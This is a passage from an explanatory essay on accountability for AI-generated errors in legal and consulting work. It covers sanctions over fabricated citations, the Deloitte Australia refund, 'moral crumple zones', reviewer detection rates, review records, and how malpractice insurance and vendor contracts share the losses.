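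The judge's decision not to penalize the firm is harder to defend. She found that it had acted reasonably, since it had warned its lawyers about AI in 2023 and required both permission and full checks. But Lunsford described a long-standing practice in which junior lawyers did not check what partners added. A firm that tolerates this has a weak review process, even if its AI policy requires full checks. Other firms may not get the same treatment, because the usual federal rule on signing court papers makes a firm share responsibility unless the circumstances are exceptional. The judge could not apply that rule here because it excludes motions about the exchange of evidence.

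Butler Snow still spent heavily on another firm, which had 28 lawyers check more than 2,400 citations in 330 earlier filings. They found no more invented citations. Butler Snow argued that real cases supported the same legal points as the invented ones, but the judge called this luck and said it did not make up for the waste.

She chose severe sanctions because she thought fines had failed to deter lawyers. A rough calculation supports her view. If checking a brief's citations takes two hours and the lawyer values each hour at $300 (the hours and rate are invented), skipping the check saves $600. A $3,000 fine outweighs that saving only if more than one unchecked brief in five leads to a fine. Embarrassment is a further deterrent, but the lawyers most tempted to skip the check may be the ones who think they will never be caught.

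Courts differ over how to treat people who signed with little control over the work. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that a Delaware magistrate judge found three lawyers in breach, fined two of them $3,000 and spared the third, who had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for it. Data Privacy and Security Insider describes a case in which the court fined lawyers who had signed without reading but spared an associate because his supervisors had put him in a difficult position. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found both a senior lawyer and the local lawyer who signed at her request in breach. It also criticised the senior lawyer for firing the new lawyer who had drafted the document instead of treating the mistake as a lesson.

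A lawyer's response to the discovery of an error can matter as much as the error. Vaquill quotes a federal appeals court that fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter sanction had she been more forthcoming. A Colorado court gave a lawyer who falsely blamed an intern a suspension of a year and a day, but held back most of it on condition of good behaviour.

### Deloitte Australia's refund

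Consultants usually have no licence to lose. In 2025 Deloitte Australia gave the Australian government a report, worth about A$440,000, on a computer system that helps penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that its team had used a generative AI model, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The department that commissioned the report maintained that its recommendations still stood.

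An advantage of holding a firm responsible is that the client could get money back without finding out which employee had failed to check the references. But a refund gives the public much less information than Judge Manasco's order, and another client of the same team would learn little from it about how the review had gone wrong.

In all three cases, an outsider with a reason to read closely caught the errors that the internal review should have caught. The debt-claim firm can't rely on such a reader, because many of the people it pursues will have no lawyer and some will pay a wrong sum without arguing.

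### The moral crumple zone

The harder objection to sign-off is that it can put the blame on someone who, unlike the people discussed so far, did not have every chance to check the work. Madeleine Elish gave this problem its best-known name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over what the system did.

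One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. Accounts of the crash focused on their errors. But pilots who rarely fly by hand at high altitude get little practice at it, and these pilots had to take over suddenly with unreliable readings. Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made mistakes, but she objects that more of the blame fell on the last people to touch the controls than on those who had designed the cockpit and the training.

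Another of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island, the nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979. A control-room light went out when the system signalled a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. Operators took the unlit light as evidence that the valve had closed, much as a reviewer may take an agent's green tick as evidence that somebody has checked the sum.

The debt-claim solicitor could easily end up in this position. A full-time solicitor has time to read only about 690 of the month's 1,000 documents. If the firm insists on a signature for all of them, about 17 or 18 faulty documents will go out. The solicitor will have read roughly eight of these and missed the errors. More diligence could not have caught the other nine, because the solicitor had no time to open them, but the regulator would find the same signature on all the faulty documents.

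In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms and argued that people generally can't do what such policies ask of them. He also argued that requiring oversight anyway can make matters worse, because it reassures the public about a flawed system and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility for the algorithm to the front-line staff who make the final decision.

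Green would put the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would then have a say. He was writing about governments, which people can't leave for a competitor, so his conclusions don't automatically apply to a law firm. His demand for evidence still applies, because a firm that tells clients a solicitor reviews everything should know what share of errors its solicitors catch. Planting errors in the work they review is a practical way to find out.

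### The case for one answerable person

Without a named person, a client may have nobody to hold to account. The firm can blame the vendor, the vendor can blame the company that trained the model, and each can point to a contract that the client never saw. A client who receives a claim for the wrong sum shouldn't have to work out which of them caused it. A named solicitor gives the client someone to go to first, and can also stop a bad document before it goes out.

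Liability also gives the firm a reason to pay for checking. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand suggested that failing to take a precaution is negligent when

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident without it and *L* is the resulting loss. This is close to Deming's rule for inspecting parts, except that Hand included losses to other people. The debt-claim firm had no financial reason to review when its clients absorbed most of each loss. If they can recover the full amount from the firm, it has one.

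This is a strong argument for making the firm pay, but a weaker one for punishing the individual who signed. An employed solicitor can't hire a second reviewer or replace a bad agent. If the solicitor bears the penalty while the partners keep the savings, the partners have little reason to change anything. The argument also assumes that someone notices the errors, but most of the wrong sums that unrepresented debtors pay may go unnoticed.

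Elish's objection and the case for a named person conflict less than they seem to. A client needs compensation whether or not the solicitor was to blame, but blaming the solicitor is fair only if they could have done better. A firm can compensate the client in full while a regulator separately considers whether anyone, including the partner who set the caseload, could have prevented the mistake.

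### What the person who signs needs

To stop an error, a reviewer needs the time to open the document, evidence to compare it with, the competence to see the problem, and the authority to hold the document back. If any one of these is missing, the error goes out. The detection rate is therefore a product:

*d* = time × evidence × competence × authority

Each factor is the share of errors that get past that obstacle, having passed the ones before it. Suppose that the solicitor has time to open 70% of the faulty documents, that the file contains the necessary evidence for 90% of those, that the solicitor recognises the error in 80% of the remaining cases, and that the firm respects a refusal to sign in 95% of them. The detection rate is then about 48%. A manager might conclude that the solicitor is careless and send them on a course. But a solicitor who recognised every error would still catch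 only 60%. Enough time to open every document would raise the rate to 68%, and would do more than perfect competence. (All these shares are invented.)

The same conditions help explain why some of the sanctions seem fairer than others. Cranford had access to legal databases, the training to use them and only five citations to look up, but he may have lacked authority, since he would have been checking his own supervisor's work. Lunsford had no such excuse. The Delaware lawyer who received a brief at the last minute lacked time, but he could have refused to sign it. Courts will normally expect a lawyer in that position to refuse, so a firm has to let its lawyers refuse without risking their jobs.

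A fifth condition is a record of the review. It prevents few errors by itself, but without it nobody can tell afterwards which of the other four was missing. For a debt claim, it could look like this:

| Entry | Example | What it helps to settle later |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact file that the solicitor approved | Whether anyone changed the claim after the review |
| Agent | The model, instructions and tools in use that day | Whether an update caused the error |
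| Evidence opened | Invoice, contract, bank records to 3 October | Whether the missing payment was in the file |
| Result of each test | Principal: £4,180, matched to the invoice and two payments | What the reviewer compared |
| Doubts and changes | Delivery date corrected; client confirmed the debtor's address | Whether the reviewer noticed a problem and resolved it |
| Time and workload | 14 minutes; 31st document of the day | Whether the reviewer had a fair chance |
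| Decision | Name, time, and approval or refusal | Who answers, and whether someone overruled them |

Software can fill in most of this record. If the rest takes one minute a document, the invented firm will spend about 17 hours and £1,700 a month on it, a noticeable addition to its £25,000 review budget. The firm could keep the full record for court claims and a shorter one for reminders.

A review record can become another formality. A solicitor can open the bank records without reading them, and anyone who has to tick seven boxes a thousand times will learn to tick them quickly. Entries that require a specific answer, such as the date of the last payment, are harder to fake than a box marked "checked". Sullivan & Cromwell's tracking could show that a lawyer had finished a course, but not that the lawyer had opened a case. A review record can also hurt the solicitor it ought to protect,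 since it might show that they spent 40 seconds on the claim. That seems a fair risk if it also shows that the firm had scheduled 60 claims that afternoon.

### How firm, insurer and vendor share the loss

Professional liability insurance, known as malpractice cover in the US and professional indemnity cover in Britain, pays to defend professionals against clients' claims and compensates clients for covered losses. According to The Daily Record's *AI hasn’t triggered flood of legal malpractice claims, but insurers watching* (2026), lawyers' insurers in August 2026 were not broadly excluding AI or raising premiums because of it, but they were urging firms to adopt policies on AI use and verify the output. One insurer said AI was part of the facts in some claims but was not yet causing many by itself.

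Other reports are more worrying. Keckley (2026), in *Survey Finds Legal Malpractice Claim Frequency Grew In 2025*, reports that insurers saw claims become more frequent for the first time in several years, amid concerns that included uncontrolled use of AI. Snape (2026), in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, reports that insurers' losses are rising as lawyers adopt AI. Neither trend shows how many of the extra claims AI caused. These reports may also differ from The Daily Record's because it spoke to a few insurance professionals who sell policies in Maryland, while the survey covered a wider market.

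Malpractice policies typically don't cover court sanctions, disciplinary penalties or fines. So insurance can spread the client's loss over thousands of firms, but the person who signed bears the penalty. Clients can also suffer a loss that money only partly repairs. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. After he filed more false citations, the judge entered judgment against his client without a trial and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

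Other kinds of insurance are changing faster. General liability policies cover injury, damage to property and certain harms such as defamation. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains that from January 2026, US insurers could add standard wording to exclude such claims if they arise from generative AI. Before then, most policies did not mention AI, so a firm could argue that they covered it. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported growing interest in exclusions. By November, exclusions were also spreading through errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). An accountant or consultant therefore has reason to read the next renewal closely. Solicitors in England and Wales have more protection, because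 the SRA sets minimum terms for their compulsory insurance and limits what insurers may exclude.

Vendors often bear little of the loss. Software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability to about a year's fees, and many make the customer responsible for checking the output. A firm can try to negotiate a higher limit for errors it could not have detected, such as those from an unannounced update. It should at least ask for notice of updates and for the logs needed to trace an error. Vendors can also insure their own systems, as Doctronic did with malpractice cover.

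The division of a loss depends heavily on the size of each error. Suppose that the debt-claim firm pays the first £10,000 of every claim, called the excess, and the insurer pays the rest:

| Loss | The firm pays | The insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| One error costing £2,000 | £2,000 | £0 |
| One error costing £200,000 | £10,000 | £190,000 |
| 300 errors costing £2,000 each, treated as separate claims | £600,000 | £0 |
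| The same 300 errors, treated as one claim | £10,000 | £590,000 |

If the vendor's liability is capped at a year's fees of £12,000, recovering the full amount would barely change the last three rows. Insurance would not pay for any of the 12 ordinary errors the firm releases each month, so it is a poor reason to review less.

The last two rows matter more for an agent than for a human drafter, because one faulty update can put the same mistake into hundreds of documents before anyone notices. The policy's aggregation clause determines whether those mistakes count as one claim. The standard wording for English solicitors treats similar mistakes in "a series of related matters or transactions" as one claim. In *AIG Europe v Woodman* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that the transactions must have some connection with each other. Mistakes in three hundred debt claims against unrelated debtors,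 for unrelated clients, might therefore not count as one claim. Some policies cap the total excess a firm pays in a year. The firm should ask its insurer about the aggregation clause and any such cap before the agent starts work.
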